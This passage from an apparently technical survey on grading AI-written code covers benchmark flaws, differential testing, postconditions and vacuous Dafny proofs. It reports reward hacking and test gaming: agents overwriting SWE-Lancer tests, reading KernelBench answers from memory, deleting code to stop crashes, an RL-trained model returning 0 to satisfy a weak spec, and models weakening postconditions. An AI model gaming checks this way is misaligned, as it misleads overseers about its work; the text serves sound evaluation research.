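- A further version, τ³-bench, changed 29 of the 50 airline tasks. *Policy Loopholes in Agent Evaluation* (2026) looked at seven of them where the policy was ambiguous, and found that the fixes altered the customer's instructions or the expected actions but left the policy as it was.
- *J-tau* (2026), a Japanese version, repairs both the tasks and the scoring, and reports that the original scoring inflated some models' results.

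These repairs dealt mostly with wrong or unclear answers, and an agent can still pass some tasks by doing nothing. Zhang and colleagues audited 146 airline and banking tasks in τ²-bench. In 24 of them, all from the airline set, the correct solution leaves the database unchanged. On 23 of those, the grader checks nothing else, so an agent that does nothing gets full marks. On another 33 tasks, the grader fails an agent for doing nothing, but it catches only 53% of near-misses on average.

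The refusal tasks are worth keeping, because a customer-service agent needs to know when to refuse. Test designers can pair each forbidden request with a similar one that the rules allow, and give credit only if the agent handles both correctly. An agent that does nothing then fails every pair, and so does one that grants every request.

### Patches that pass the tests on SWE-bench Verified

A test suite that rejects every stub can still accept a program that is wrong on inputs the tests don't cover, as happened with some of the crash repairs. Wang, Pradel and Liu (2025) measured this on SWE-bench Verified in *Are "Solved Issues" in SWE-bench Really Solved Correctly?* They studied 877 patches from three AI tools, all counted as correct by the benchmark.

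SWE-bench runs only the test files that the developers changed when they fixed the issue. Wang and colleagues also ran the project's other test files, ignoring failures that concerned only coding style, such as stray spaces at the end of a line. They found that 7.8% of the patches broke something, and correcting for this lowered the tools' scores by an average of 4.5 points. The tests already exist, so running the full suite takes only computing time.

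A tool called PatchDiff has an AI model write tests that pass with one patch and fail with another. It found that 29.6% of the AI patches behaved differently from the human fix. Most of these patches had passed the full test suite.

The researchers inspected 77 of the patches that behaved differently to find out how many were wrong. They judged 22 incorrect and 4 correct, and couldn't decide on the other 51. A patch can differ from the human fix without being wrong, most often because the issue doesn't specify the behaviour in question. The input that shows the difference may also be invalid, so that no particular result is required, or the developers may have included an unrelated change in their fix.

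In one undecided case, the plotting library Matplotlib crashed when saving figures that contained a component it couldn't save. The AI patch left that component empty when the figure was reloaded, while the human fix kept it available. It was unclear from the issue which behaviour users needed.

A clearer failure came from the mathematics library SymPy. When automatic evaluation was off, the library wrongly rejected ordinary points as having imaginary coordinates. The AI patch skipped the check for imaginary coordinates whenever evaluation was off. The library then accepted ordinary points, but it also accepted points that really had imaginary coordinates, which it is supposed to reject.

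Wang and colleagues estimate that 11.0% of the accepted patches are wrong, which would inflate the tools' scores by 6.4 points (the paper's abstract gives 6.2). This counts only patches they were sure about. If all the undecided ones were also wrong, the share would be about 31%. The three tools are weak by current standards, solving between 53.0% and 62.2% of the tasks by the benchmark's own count. Newer systems may make fewer mistakes of this kind, but the weakness in the grader doesn't depend on the model.

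### Tests written by the model under test

When a model writes both the program and its tests, both may contain the same mistake. Suppose the model wrongly assumes that `total` should skip malformed lines. It may write a test that expects `Ok(5)` for the lines `2`, `x` and `3`, and its program will pass. Submitting a stub that returns `Ok(0)` won't reveal the mistake, because the test will reject the stub.

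Tests written from finished code are more likely to repeat the code's mistakes. *Mutation-Guided Unit Test Generation with a Large Language Model* (2025) reports that comments in the code can lead a model to copy the code's logic instead of testing it. It is safer to generate the tests from the task description before the program is written, preferably with a different model, though two models can still misread the description in the same way.

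Shi, Luo and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Coverage and Mutation*, examined 14,320 tests that four models wrote for 895 complex Java functions. About 28% were unusable. These included 1,073 placeholders from one test-writing tool, each containing `assertTrue(true)`, which passes for any program that compiles. Another 623 expected a different answer from the one the function gave, which the researchers treated as correct.

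The usable tests were fairly good at detecting wrong results. When the researchers changed a return value that a test reached, the test's assertions caught the change 84.2% of the time, so many constant programs would fail such tests. The tests were less thorough in their choice of inputs. They tried a missing value (`null`) in only 34.8% of the cases where they could have, an empty input in 38.8% and a negative number in 23.8%. They did even worse on error-handling code.

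Graders that models write for whole tasks have a different problem, which is that they often reject correct solutions. Zhang and colleagues ran the model GLM-5.2 in seven standard agent programs and had it write graders for 33 command-line tasks without seeing a solution. The graders rejected an attempt that did nothing on 64% to 94% of tasks, but accepted the reference solution on only 30% to 42%. Some of these errors occurred because the agent never finished the grader. The researchers' own system raised these rates to 97% and 45%.

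On another benchmark, that system read about 1.7 million tokens (pieces of text) for each grader it wrote, most of them from a cache. Those tokens may cost less than a developer's time, but someone still has to check that the grader accepts a correct solution.

### What hidden tests cost

If a model can read the tests, it can store the answers:

```rust
if text == "2\n3" { return Ok(5); }
```

A program with one such line per test passes them all, and the formula pᵏ no longer applies. The grader must therefore hide at least some of its tests and prevent the submitted program from accessing them while it runs.

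Some benchmarks have failed to protect their tests or answers. Zhu and colleagues found that SWE-Lancer, a benchmark of freelance programming jobs, kept its tests in a password-protected archive whose contents an agent could overwrite without the password. An agent could replace the tests with one that always passes and score 100% without solving anything. KernelBench, which tests code for graphics processors, left the correct answers in the processor's memory, where a program could find them by reading out of bounds. A memory safety check would have protected the functional tests in that case.

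Good hidden tests also take a lot of skilled work. Zhang and colleagues report that 93 developers screened 1,699 SWE-bench tasks to produce SWE-bench Verified. The developers flagged 61.1% of the tasks for tests that might reject valid solutions, and the screening discarded 68.3% overall. A later audit still found that 26 of the 500 tasks in the final set had tests that accepted wrong patches.

Benchmarks still need maintenance after release. *WorkBench Revisited* (2026) lists corrections to a 2024 benchmark of office tasks. A date calculation was off by one day, which made several answers wrong. In all ten tasks that involved sending an email, the prompt and the answer key represented line breaks differently, so an agent that copied the requested text exactly as shown would fail.

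Tests that depend on outside services can break without anyone editing them. OSWorld tests agents on ordinary computer programs, and some of its graders check for particular elements on live websites. By the time Zhu and colleagues examined it, changes to those websites had broken 13 of its 46 Chrome browser tasks. This lowered the best open-source agent's measured success rate across those 46 tasks by 28 points.

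## Adding reference outputs

Somebody has to work out the expected answer to every test, which limits how many tests a grader can have. A *reference output*, the answer of a trusted program on the same input, removes this limit. Ten thousand inputs then take hardly more human effort than ten. Testers call the method *differential testing*, and it has five steps:

1. Choose a trusted program R that does the same task.
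2. Generate inputs that satisfy the precondition P.
3. Run R and the submitted program C on each input.
4. Normalise both outputs by removing differences that don't matter, such as extra spaces.
5. Compare the outputs, and reject C if any pair differs.

C passes if the normalised outputs always match:

for every generated x with P(x), norm(C(x)) = norm(R(x))

*AdaTrans* (2026), which describes a system for translating C programs into Rust, gives a typical example. For each programming problem, the developers wrote a script that generates random inputs within the problem's limits, such as the maximum length of an array. They ran the original C program on these inputs, stored its answers, and compared each translation's answers with them. This check can miss bugs that none of the generated inputs trigger. In *Re-Testing LLM-Based C-to-Rust Translations Against Their Original C*, Hassnain (2026)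 found a translation that had passed even though it panics when the input is 1, a value the script never generated.

### A ten-line reference for `total`

A reference can be slower and plainer than the program it checks. This one adds the numbers in a 128-bit integer, which is too big to overflow here, and checks only at the end whether the sum fits into 64 bits:

```rust
fn reference(text: &str) -> Option<u64> {
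    let mut sum: u128 = 0;
    for line in text.lines() {
        match line.parse::<u64>() {
            Ok(n) => sum += n as u128,
            Err(_) => return None,
        }
    }
    u64::try_from(sum).ok()
}
```

The description of `total` doesn't fix the wording of its errors, so the reference returns `None` for any error. The grader converts the submitted program's answer in the same way before comparing:

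```rust
assert_eq!(total(&text).ok(), reference(&text));
```

Comparing outputs with a reference can still miss a useless program if the inputs are random. Suppose the grader builds each text from ten random characters, drawn from the 95 printable ones and the line break. Only 12 of these 96 characters can appear in a well-formed text: the digits, the line break and the plus sign, which Rust's parser allows before a number. The chance that all ten characters come from this group is (12/96)¹⁰, or less than one in a billion. The reference therefore returns an error for practically every text, and a program that rejects everything would probably pass a million of these tests.

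The table shows how the grader would treat four faulty versions on different kinds of input. The last faulty version differs from the correct one only in using `wrapping_add` instead of `checked_add`.

| Generated texts | Always `Ok(0)` | Always an error | Error-swallowing | Wraps on overflow |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ten random characters | rejects | accepts | rejects | accepts |
| Valid numbers, small sum | rejects | rejects | accepts | accepts |
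| Valid numbers, sum too large | rejects | accepts | accepts | rejects |

A generator that mixes all three kinds would reject all four versions.

Shen and colleagues had the same problem when they built PatchBench. One of the test programs for the chemistry library RDKit takes a file in a particular molecule format. Raw fuzzer output would have produced the failure result every time, so they wrapped each input in the smallest file that the library would accept. A simple safeguard is to count how many generated inputs the reference handles without an error. If the count is close to zero, the grader can't distinguish a working program from one that rejects every input.

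Inputs that break the precondition cause a different problem, because the reference's output for them is meaningless. *CodeContests+* (Wang, Liu and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of ordering the points of a graph so that every arrow points from an earlier point to a later one. If the arrows form a loop, no such order exists, but whatever the reference prints still becomes the "expected" answer. The researchers found that invalid inputs were one of the main causes of wrong verdicts in CodeContests, a widely used set of programming problems.

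Their remedy uses two AI agents. One writes a program that generates inputs, and the other writes a validator that checks them against the problem's stated limits and sends back any errors for correction. The researchers test each validator on the sample inputs in the problem statement. This catches a validator that is too strict, but not one that fails to check a limit.

### Human solutions and earlier versions

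Benchmarks often come with a human solution, which is why PatchBench and the study of SWE-bench Verified could compare AI patches with human ones. Outside benchmarks, human solutions are rarely available, because a developer who already had one would seldom need the AI's. Sometimes part of a human solution is available as a test, because developers who fix a crash often add a test that records the right answer. Yu, Shi and colleagues (2026), in *Patch Validation in Automated Vulnerability Repair*, collected such tests for 209 faults. Of the AI patches that stopped the crash and passed the older tests, more than 40% failed the new ones.

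Human solutions also contain mistakes and arbitrary choices. *Patch correctness in automated program repair* (Wu, Feng and colleagues, 2026) reviews a study that compared the behaviour of 638 patches with that of human fixes on random inputs. The comparison caught 274 of the 381 patches that earlier researchers had labelled wrong. It also flagged 16 of the 257 they had labelled correct. Ten of these were in fact wrong, and the other six were false alarms, caused partly by invalid inputs and by flaws or optimisations in the human fix.

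For a repair or a rewrite, the program before the change is always available. Sarker and Lahiri use it as the reference on every input that didn't crash it. In one of their examples, a faulty repair to the smart-card library OpenSC inverts a condition, so it rejects every valid file name. The repair compiles, stops the crash and passes the project's tests. Comparing the old and repaired programs on one valid name exposes the fault, because only the old program creates the file.

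Here too the choice of inputs matters. Inputs made by altering the bytes of the crashing input exposed only 10% of the faulty repairs. The 64% reported earlier came from inputs that Claude Opus 4.6 wrote after looking for a possible difference in each patch. Running each patch on the inputs written for all the others raised the figure to 71%, but false alarms rose from 18% to 30%. The faulty repairs were small alterations of the developers' own fixes, so the rates may differ for patches that models write.

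Many of the false alarms came from changes the developers had intended. The OpenSC function described earlier, which freed a record and then read it, also carried on after a negative error code. The developers' fix makes it stop and return the error. The old program hadn't crashed on those inputs, so the comparison flags the correct fix.

A developer can prevent such alarms by stating where the two versions should agree. Ismayilzada, Ur Rahman and colleagues (2023), in *Poracle*, call this a *preservation condition*, written φ:

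for every x, if φ(x) holds, then old(x) = new(x)

If the old program is the panicking version of `total`, a suitable φ is that every line holds a number and the sum fits. A new version that rejects everything violates the condition, but one that swallows errors satisfies it, because φ excludes malformed texts. The grader needs a separate test for malformed texts. Of the patches that Poracle rejected in a set of 458, 99% were wrong. Somebody has to write φ for each fault, but this takes much less work than writing a full specification.

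### The original of a translation

When a model translates a program into another language, the original program is the obvious reference. Hassnain re-tested published translations from eleven C-to-Rust systems and found 160 defects, 93 of them wrong outputs or crashes on ordinary inputs. The systems' own checks had accepted 86 of the faulty translations. In 81 of those 86 cases, the check as released never compared the translation with the original on an input that exposes the defect.

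The most extreme case was VERT, which uses the Kani verifier to compare each translation with the original C code. Kani never reached the line that makes the comparison in any of the 90 recorded passes. One accepted function returns 9 where the C code returns 15. A stub would also have passed this check, so submitting one would have revealed the problem.

C leaves the result of some operations undefined, so a translation can't get those wrong. Hassnain therefore counted a difference only if the C program ran without sanitizer errors under two compilers and gave the same result at three optimisation levels. The C program can also be wrong, and in 12 of the 160 defects the Rust followed a bug fix or a recorded expected answer instead.

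Hassnain also planted small bugs in the translations to see how many the new tests would catch. The tests caught from 20% of them for one system to 91% for another, so the translations probably have more than 160 defects.

### Slow programs and majority votes

For a new program, the reference can be a slow but obvious solution. *HARDTESTGEN* (2025) describes a card game in which a wild card can stand for any of seven letters. A model that couldn't solve the problem efficiently could still write a program that tries every combination, up to 7ⁿ for rows of n cards. The program's answers were all correct for rows of up to ten cards, but it was too slow for longer rows. A reference like this can't expose faults that appear only on large inputs.

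Another option is to have several models write the program and treat the most common answer as correct. *Reducing Hallucinations in LLM-Generated Code via Semantic Triangulation* (2025) distinguishes plurality voting, which takes the most frequent behaviour, from majority voting, which also requires at least half of the programs to share that behaviour. Both methods work well only if the programs make different mistakes.

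*N-Version Programming with Coding Agents* (Ron, Baudry and Monperrus, 2026) tested this with a specification from a 1986 experiment, for a program that decides whether to launch a missile interceptor based on the geometry of radar points. The researchers collected 48 programs from different combinations of agent, model and programming language, and ran each on a million random inputs. Two or more programs failed together on 429 inputs, compared with the 115 expected if their failures had been independent. Many of the programs used the circle through three points where the task needed the smallest circle containing them.

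Voting still reduced the average number of failures, from 387 for a single program to 131 for a majority of three. If the programs had failed independently, the average would have fallen below one. *A Systematic Methodology for Evaluating Failure Independence in LLM-Generated Code* (2026) proposes measuring the actual reduction as a share of the reduction expected under independence. That share is about two thirds here. Much of the reduction came from outvoting a single bad program, which accounted for more than half of all the failures.

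A vote can also reject the only correct program. In `total`, a blank line counts as malformed because Rust's parser rejects an empty string. If two of three models write programs that skip blank lines, the vote rejects the third program, which follows the description.

### What to compare

A grader can compare a function's return value with the reference, or compare everything a program prints, its exit code, and the files it writes. For a library, it can also compare the calls the library makes back into the user's code.

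A check that compares only part of a program's result can miss faults. Three translations in Hassnain's study passed for this reason, even though the check ran an input that exposes the defect. One was a version of `head`, a tool that prints the start of a file, and it lost 4,095 bytes of the test file. The test had sent the output to a device that accepts no data, so nobody noticed the missing bytes.

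Graders that compare too much output reject good programs. Times, random numbers and memory addresses can change between runs, so graders often run the reference several times and ignore whatever varies. They also need a tolerance for small rounding differences, which Hassnain set at about one part in a million for some systems. Each exception also means the grader can miss real errors. AutoPatchBench, for example, ignores any field with "time" in its name, so it would miss a wrong `timeout`.

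Some tasks have several correct answers. For example, a graph may have many valid orders, and a program that prints a different one from the reference isn't wrong. For such tasks, *CodeContests+* adds problem-specific checkers. *Solvita* (2026), a system for competitive programming, has a model write a checker that verifies the answer directly instead of comparing it with a reference.

The problem remains if a model writes tests from the reference instead of comparing outputs directly. Wu and colleagues describe a project that used the human fixes to strengthen the tests for all 500 tasks in SWE-bench Verified. In 53 tasks, the project's researchers found new tests that depended on incidental behavior of the human fix, and they had to revise or remove those tests.

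### AutoPatchBench

In April 2025, Meta released AutoPatchBench, an early attempt to measure how many AI repairs pass a comparison with the human fix. It contains 136 faults that fuzzers had found in C and C++ projects. Meta tested several models on the 113 easier ones, where the cause lies in a single function. It gave each model the crash report and the source code of the functions on the crash stack, and the model had to rewrite one of those functions. If the program didn't compile or still crashed, the model got the error message and tried again.

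The models produced a patch that compiled and stopped the crash in about 60% of cases. Meta then fuzzed each patched program for ten minutes and compared its internal state with that of the human-repaired program. Only 5% to 11% of cases passed both checks. Gemini 1.5 Pro fell from 61.1% to 5.3%. The models are old and couldn't repair a fault whose cause lay outside the crash stack, so these figures are weak evidence about current agents, but they show that the two grades can differ widely.

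The comparison has to allow for the model and the developers changing different functions. Suppose the developers changed `read_header`, the model changed `read_pixels`, and the lowest common caller of the two is `load_image`. A script pauses both programs in the function that calls `load_image` and compares the arguments, return values and local variables there, because both changes have taken effect by that point.

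To test this method, security experts examined 44 patches by Llama 4 Maverick that had survived the fuzzing.

| | Comparison accepts | Comparison rejects | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Experts accept | 5 | 0 | 5 |
| Experts reject | 7 | 32 | 39 |
| Total | 12 | 32 | 44 |

Fuzzing, a generic check, had accepted 39 bad patches along with the 5 good ones. The state comparison rejected 32 of the bad ones and kept all the good ones. But 7 of the 12 patches it accepted were bad, so the range of 5% to 11% is probably too generous. Some of those seven mistakes may have come from gaps in the method. In several cases, the crashing input never reached the point of comparison in the human-repaired program, and if the analysis timed out for both programs, Meta counted them as equal.

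Some of the bad patches removed or changed code just to prevent the crash. Meta calls this cheating and saw it more often when a model kept retrying within the same conversation. The later checks caught most of it.

Running the benchmark takes a lot of hardware and time. Meta's *AutoPatch* documentation, which covers a slightly larger version with 142 cases, recommends 80 or more processor cores and about 3 terabytes of storage. Meta suggests allowing up to 24 hours for the first run, which builds more than 200 software images before the evaluation starts. Later runs still take a few hours.

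### Internal state or final output

Shen and colleagues compare final output in PatchBench because two correct programs can differ internally, so comparing internal state can reject good patches. For example, the correct version of `total` keeps its sum in 64 bits, while its ten-line reference uses 128. When the sum gets too large, the correct version stops at once, but the reference reads on to the end.

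Meta's method avoids the crudest form of this problem because the changed function's own variables no longer exist when the comparison happens. But a harmless difference could still reach the caller, for instance if one patch reserves more memory than the other. The hand-checked sample is too small to show how often this happens. It contained only five good patches, and a method that wrongly rejected 40% of good patches would still keep all five about 8% of the time.

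Sarker and Lahiri's tool is more prone to false alarms because it records the values a program writes inside the changed function, so a renamed or additional variable can be enough to trigger one. Even so, they attribute only 29% of their false alarms to weaknesses in the comparison itself.

Comparing final output avoids false alarms from renamed or additional variables, but it requires preparation. For PatchBench, the researchers had to modify each fuzzing program to record its results. When a program writes files, they compare the contents, because a correct file and an empty one could produce the same return status.

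## Adding minimal postconditions

A reference output comes from a second program, which somebody has to write for each new task. A postcondition, often a single line, can partly check a program's output without computing the answer.

A grader can check a postcondition with a verifier, which tries to prove that the program always meets it, or with a *property-based test*, which runs the program on many random inputs and checks each result. Neither method needs an expected answer for any particular input. Without a postcondition, a proof shows only that the program finishes normally, so any postcondition that rules out some wrong results makes the proof more useful.

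### Two lines that fix a sum

Let a and b be texts with at least one line each, and let ab be the lines of a followed by the lines of b. `total` should obey this *joining rule*:

if total(a) = Ok(x), total(b) = Ok(y) and x + y fits into 64 bits, then total(ab) = Ok(x + y)

As a property-based test, it takes a few lines of Rust:

```rust
if let (Ok(x), Ok(y)) = (total(&a), total(&b)) {
    if let Some(sum) = x.checked_add(y) {
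        assert_eq!(total(&format!("{a}\n{b}")), Ok(sum));
    }
}
```

The generator must not end `a` with a line break. If it did, the joined text would contain a blank line, which counts as malformed, and the test would reject the correct program.

The stub that always returns `Ok(0)` passes this test, because 0 + 0 = 0. So does a program that counts lines instead of adding numbers, since ab has as many lines as a and b together. A program that always returns an error passes too, because the rule applies only when both parts succeed.

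The *one-line rule* covers the simplest texts. For every 64-bit number n:

total("n") = Ok(n)

For the text `7`, the stub returns 0, the line counter returns 1 and the third program returns an error, so this rule rejects all three. But it accepts a program that reads only the first line, as well as `largest`, the function that no generic check could distinguish from `total`.

Together, the two rules allow only one answer for each well-formed text whose sum fits. Take a text with the numbers n₁ to nₖ:

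1. If k = 1, the one-line rule fixes the answer at n₁.
2. If k > 1, split off the last line. Suppose the rules have already fixed the answer for the first k − 1 lines at their sum. The joining rule then fixes the answer for the whole text at that sum plus nₖ.

The numbers are never negative, so the sum of the first k − 1 lines fits whenever the whole sum does. A verifier that proved both rules for all texts would therefore prove that `total` adds correctly, although neither rule refers to a loop or a running sum. A property-based test gives less assurance because it can miss a fault that none of its random texts trigger.

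The rules don't specify the result for an empty text, a text whose sum is too large, or a text with a malformed line. The error-swallowing version of `total` satisfies both rules, because it adds well-formed texts correctly and counts every malformed line as 0.

### The largest number and a sorted list

`largest` also needs two conditions. The result must be at least as big as every number in the text, and it must be one of those numbers. A program that always returns the biggest 64-bit number meets the first condition, and one that returns the number on the first line meets the second. Only the right answer meets both. If two results did, each would be one of the numbers and at least as big as the other, so they would be equal.

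For a function that sorts a list in place, the usual conditions are that the list ends up in increasing order and still holds the same items. A function that overwrites every item with 0 meets the first condition, and one with an empty body meets the second. The second condition also has to check how many times each item appears, or the function could pass by turning `2`, `1`, `1` into `1`, `2`, `2`, which is in order and contains the same two numbers.

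In all three tasks, one condition accepts a stub that returns a constant, and the other accepts a stub that copies some or all of its input. Trying both kinds of stub is therefore a quick way to test any proposed postcondition.

### From range to full behaviour

One postcondition is stronger than another if every program that meets it also meets the other. Most postconditions belong to one of four kinds, roughly in order of strength:

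- *Range*: the result lies within certain limits.
- *Shape*: the result has the right form, such as a list in increasing order.
- *Relation to the input*: the result depends on the input in a stated way.
- *Full behaviour*: only correct results are allowed.

The table gives examples of each and shows which faulty versions of `total` they reject. "No addition" is the version that checks every line but never adds the numbers, so it returns `Ok(0)` for every well-formed text. The shape condition assumes that the sum fits.

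| Postcondition | Always `Ok(0)` | Always an error | First number | No addition | Error-swallowing |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Range: any number returned is at least 0 | accepts | accepts | accepts | accepts | accepts |
| Shape: an error if a line is malformed, otherwise a number | rejects | rejects | rejects | accepts | rejects |
| Relation: joining rule | accepts | accepts | rejects | accepts | accepts |
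| Relation: one-line rule | rejects | rejects | accepts | rejects | accepts |
| Both rules | rejects | rejects | rejects | rejects | accepts |
| Full behaviour | rejects | rejects | rejects | rejects | rejects |

The range condition is useless here because the result's type already excludes negative numbers. The shape condition rejects the error-swallowing version, which both rules accept, but it accepts the version without addition, which the rules reject. A grader therefore catches more bad programs by using the shape condition together with the rules.

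*A Benchmark for Vericoding* (Bursuc, Ehrenborg and colleagues, 2025) includes a specification that combines two kinds of postcondition. The task is to add two numbers written as lists of binary digits, with the lowest digit first. Every item in the result must be 0 or 1, and the value of the result must equal the sum of the two inputs. Neither condition is enough on its own. For 2 + 3, an empty list meets only the first, and a list with the single item 5 meets only the second.

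Small differences in a specification's wording can decide whether a stub passes. *Solving VeriContest with a Lean-Backed Rust Verifier* (2026) describes a task in which a function reverses the digits of a 32-bit number. The function must return 0 exactly when the reversed number doesn't fit in 32 bits. If the specification required only that the result be the reversed number or 0, a program that always returns 0 would pass.

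### Proofs with nothing to prove

Vempaty, Sompalle and colleagues (2026), in *Verified but Vacuous*, measured how often a "verified" program has any postcondition. They used Claude Opus 4.7 to repeat a 2025 method in which a model writes a program in Dafny, the verifier checks it, and a compiler turns it into Python. The model made ten attempts at each task in HumanEval, which has 164 short programming tasks, and in the harder LeetCodeDataset and LiveCodeBench v6.

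The study reports results at three levels. A program reaches Level 1 if Dafny accepts it, Level 2 if it also has any postcondition, and Level 3 if a postcondition refers to something defined in the separate specification file. In the table, the Level 1 figures are shares of all attempts, while the Level 2 and 3 figures are shares of the accepted programs. The last row is derived from the study's test results and leaves out a few accepted programs that could not be run.

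| | HumanEval | LeetCodeDataset | LiveCodeBench v6 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Attempts | 1,640 | 2,280 | 10,550 |
| Level 1: accepted by Dafny | 99.1% | 97.2% | 92.2% |
| Level 2: any postcondition | 5.3% | 9.6% | 10.6% |
| Level 3: refers to the specification | 1.9% | 2.7% | 2.3% |
| Accepted but failed the tests | 6.5% | 34.6% | 38.4% |

On HumanEval, 94.7% of the accepted programs had no postcondition. The prompt probably explains much of this. Its example showed a method without a postcondition, followed by a main program full of `expect` statements, which compare results with expected values. Dafny assumes these statements hold when it verifies the program and checks them only when the program runs. So for most programs, Dafny proved little more than termination and the absence of run-time errors.

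Vempaty and colleagues blame the way people report such results, not the method. Most of the HumanEval programs were correct, and only 6.5% of the accepted ones failed the tests. On the two harder collections, more than a third of the accepted programs failed, so a high acceptance rate was weak evidence that the code worked.

To measure Level 3, the researchers wrote a check that they call the ensures-binding gate, after Dafny's keyword for a postcondition. Let E₁ to Eₙ be a method's postconditions, and let S be the names of all the functions and predicates that the specification file defines. The gate accepts the method if:

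n ≥ 1, and at least one Eᵢ contains a name from S

The gate takes less than 10 milliseconds because it only reads the code and doesn't prove anything. It can wrongly accept or reject a postcondition. For a function that doubles a number, `ensures r == 2 * x` is a complete postcondition, but the gate rejects it because it uses no name from the specification file. On HumanEval, 3.4% of the accepted programs had a postcondition that failed the gate, and some of these postconditions may have been good. The share with a useful postcondition could therefore be higher than 1.9%, but it can't exceed 5.3%.

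The gate also accepts a reference to a condition that is too weak. In one of the paper's examples, a function should return the maximum of a list, but its postcondition refers to a predicate, `MaxCorrect`, that requires only that the result be at least 0. A program that returns 0 for the list `5`, `3`, `7` passes both Dafny and the gate.

The researchers' own system, VCG, writes a specification and a program in Dafny, applies the gate to each component and can translate the result into Rust. On a Rust version of the MBPP programming tasks, every component passed the gate in 1,080 programs, but 124 of them (11.48%) failed hidden tests. On a set of LeetCode problems, 229 of 1,545 such programs (14.82%) failed. Possible causes include weak postconditions, faults in the translation and faults in the tests, but the study doesn't separate them.

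On the LeetCode problems, 1,316 programs passed the tests, but only 535 of them (40.7%) also passed the benchmark's full evaluation, which compares the preconditions and postconditions with trusted ones. Many correct programs therefore had specifications that didn't match the task.

On HumanEval, 80.2% of programs with a postcondition passed the tests, compared with 94.2% of those without. This doesn't show that writing postconditions makes code worse, because only 86 programs had one and the model may have written them mostly for harder tasks.

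### Rewarding a result of zero

A weak postcondition does more harm in training, where a model can learn to exploit it. In *Automating Formal Verification with Reinforcement Learning and Recursive Inference*, Tan (2026) trained a small open model, Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, on 618 programming tasks with Dafny specifications. A program scored 1 if Dafny verified it, 0.1 if it only compiled and 0 otherwise. The average score on 265 held-out tasks rose from 0.022 to 0.581.

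Tan then read the answers the training run had logged for five held-out tasks. One task, Cowbell Packing, took two whole numbers and a list of whole numbers, and its specification required only that the result be at least 0, a pure range condition. The model's entire solution was `result := 0;`, which Dafny verified and which received full marks.

In another task, which asked for the remaining area of a farm, the specification defined a helper function that calculates the answer, and the model called it. Unlike the Cowbell program, this program is correct and would be fine in a product, but it earns the model a full reward without solving anything. Five tasks are too few to show how much of the rise to 0.581 came from either trick.

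For the next run, Tan had Claude Opus 4.5 rate 2,334 Dafny tasks for difficulty, for how well the specification matched the description, and for how much of the solution the specification gave away. Of these, 1,149 passed the filter. In the collection that had supplied the original training tasks, 196 of 677 passed. The held-out score now peaked at 0.247 and fell to 0.097 by the end of training. Since the filter also removed easy tasks, the lower scores in this run don't measure the effect of weak postconditions alone.

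A model can also weaken a good postcondition. The benchmark by Bursuc and colleagues, which contains 12,504 specifications for Dafny, the Rust verifier Verus and the proof assistant Lean, guards against models replacing a postcondition with `ensures true`. The simplest defence is to let the model edit only the code and the proof. Tan's grader instead compared the submitted conditions with the originals and gave no reward if they had changed.

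Comparing the conditions isn't always enough, because a model could keep the line `ensures MaxCorrect(nums, result)` and rewrite `MaxCorrect` so that it is always true. *AxDafny* (Breen, Letson and colleagues, 2026) describes a system that requires every original condition to remain in the file, rejects commands that make Dafny skip a proof, and has another AI model look for rewritten definitions.

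None of this helps if the original specification was weak. Bursuc and colleagues inspected a random sample of successful solutions by hand and found that about 9% of the specifications were too weak and another 15% were poor translations from another language.

Wrong answers become rare when people take more care over the specifications. Breen and colleagues wrote Dafny specifications for 250 competition problems and had an AI model compare each with the original problem, which led to corrections in 14. Their system then produced verified programs for 127 of the 200 easy and medium problems. When these programs were translated into Python, 38 passed the original tests and 89 ran out of time or memory. None gave a wrong answer, although some of the 89 might have done so if they had finished. The specifications set no limit on time or memory, and slow programs are often easier to verify.

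### What developers assert in practice

Developers who use verifiers often add their own properties to the default checks. Kolyakov and colleagues studied 24 projects and found such properties in all 12 that use Kani and 10 of the 12 that use CBMC. The table shows the three most common kinds, which correspond roughly to range, shape and relation to the input. The "Harnesses" column gives the average share of harnesses that include the property, within the projects that use it.

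| Property of the result | CBMC projects | CBMC harnesses | Kani projects | Kani harnesses |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Within limits, or a valid pointer | 83% | 32% | 83% | 36% |
| Valid structure | 25% | 60% | 67% | 17% |
| Correct relation to the input | 50% | 35% | 100% | 69% |

The average CBMC project asserts a correct relation in about 18% of its harnesses, counting CBMC projects that never do so as zero, compared with 69% for Kani. The tools may not be the reason for this difference, because the two groups contain different kinds of software. CBMC users in this sample mostly check C libraries for cryptography and embedded devices, where memory errors are a constant danger.

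Postconditions can be short. A harness from Amazon's aws-c-common library checks an addition function that returns the maximum 64-bit integer instead of overflowing. Its postcondition describes the function's full behaviour in two lines, one for sums that fit and one for sums that don't. The median harness in the study has seven lines of code.

Short conditions can still be wrong. The researchers had an AI model flag suspicious properties, reviewed them and found errors in 35 harnesses, fewer than 2% of the total. Of these, 34 still passed verification. This one comes from Amazon's encryption library s2n-tls:

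```c
assert((hi << 8) | lo == *dest);
```

The assertion is meant to check that two bytes, `hi` and `lo`, combine into the number at `dest`. But C evaluates `==` before `|`, so the program compares only `lo` with that number, then ORs the result with the shifted `hi`. Whenever `hi` isn't zero, the expression is non-zero and the assertion passes, whatever is stored at `dest`.

Other harnesses compared a value with itself or used `=`, which assigns a value, where they needed `==`. In the Rust library x86_64, the mistake was in the precondition. Part of it required an address to differ from A or from B, which every address does, and this excluded every input from the proof. The tool had nothing to check, so the harness passed. As far as the projects' histories show, AI tools helped with at most about 5% of all the harnesses, so people probably made most of these errors.

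### SPARK's five levels

Developers of aircraft and other critical software have long had to decide how much to prove. SPARK is a version of the programming language Ada with its own verifier, and AdaCore's *Applying SPARK in Practice* divides its use into five levels:

1. *Stone*: the code keeps to the SPARK language.
2. *Bronze*: the program sets every variable before reading it, and data flows only where it should.
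3. *Silver*: the program has no run-time errors.
4. *Gold*: the program also has certain key integrity properties.
5. *Platinum*: the program meets its full functional requirements.

Silver is close to the generic checks, since the tools rule out run-time errors and, in functions, infinite loops. At gold, the developer also chooses a few important properties and proves them, which corresponds to adding minimal postconditions. The stub for `total` could reach silver, but it could not reach gold if those properties included the joining rule and the one-line rule.

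AdaCore developed its guidelines for these levels with the defence company Thales. Its *Implementation Guidance for the Adoption of SPARK* orders the levels by increasing benefit and cost, so a project can set a different level for each part of its code. The slides *Levels of Software Assurance in SPARK* (2017) list work on the C-130J transport aircraft at two levels, bronze for Lockheed Martin and gold for the Royal Air Force and BAE Systems.

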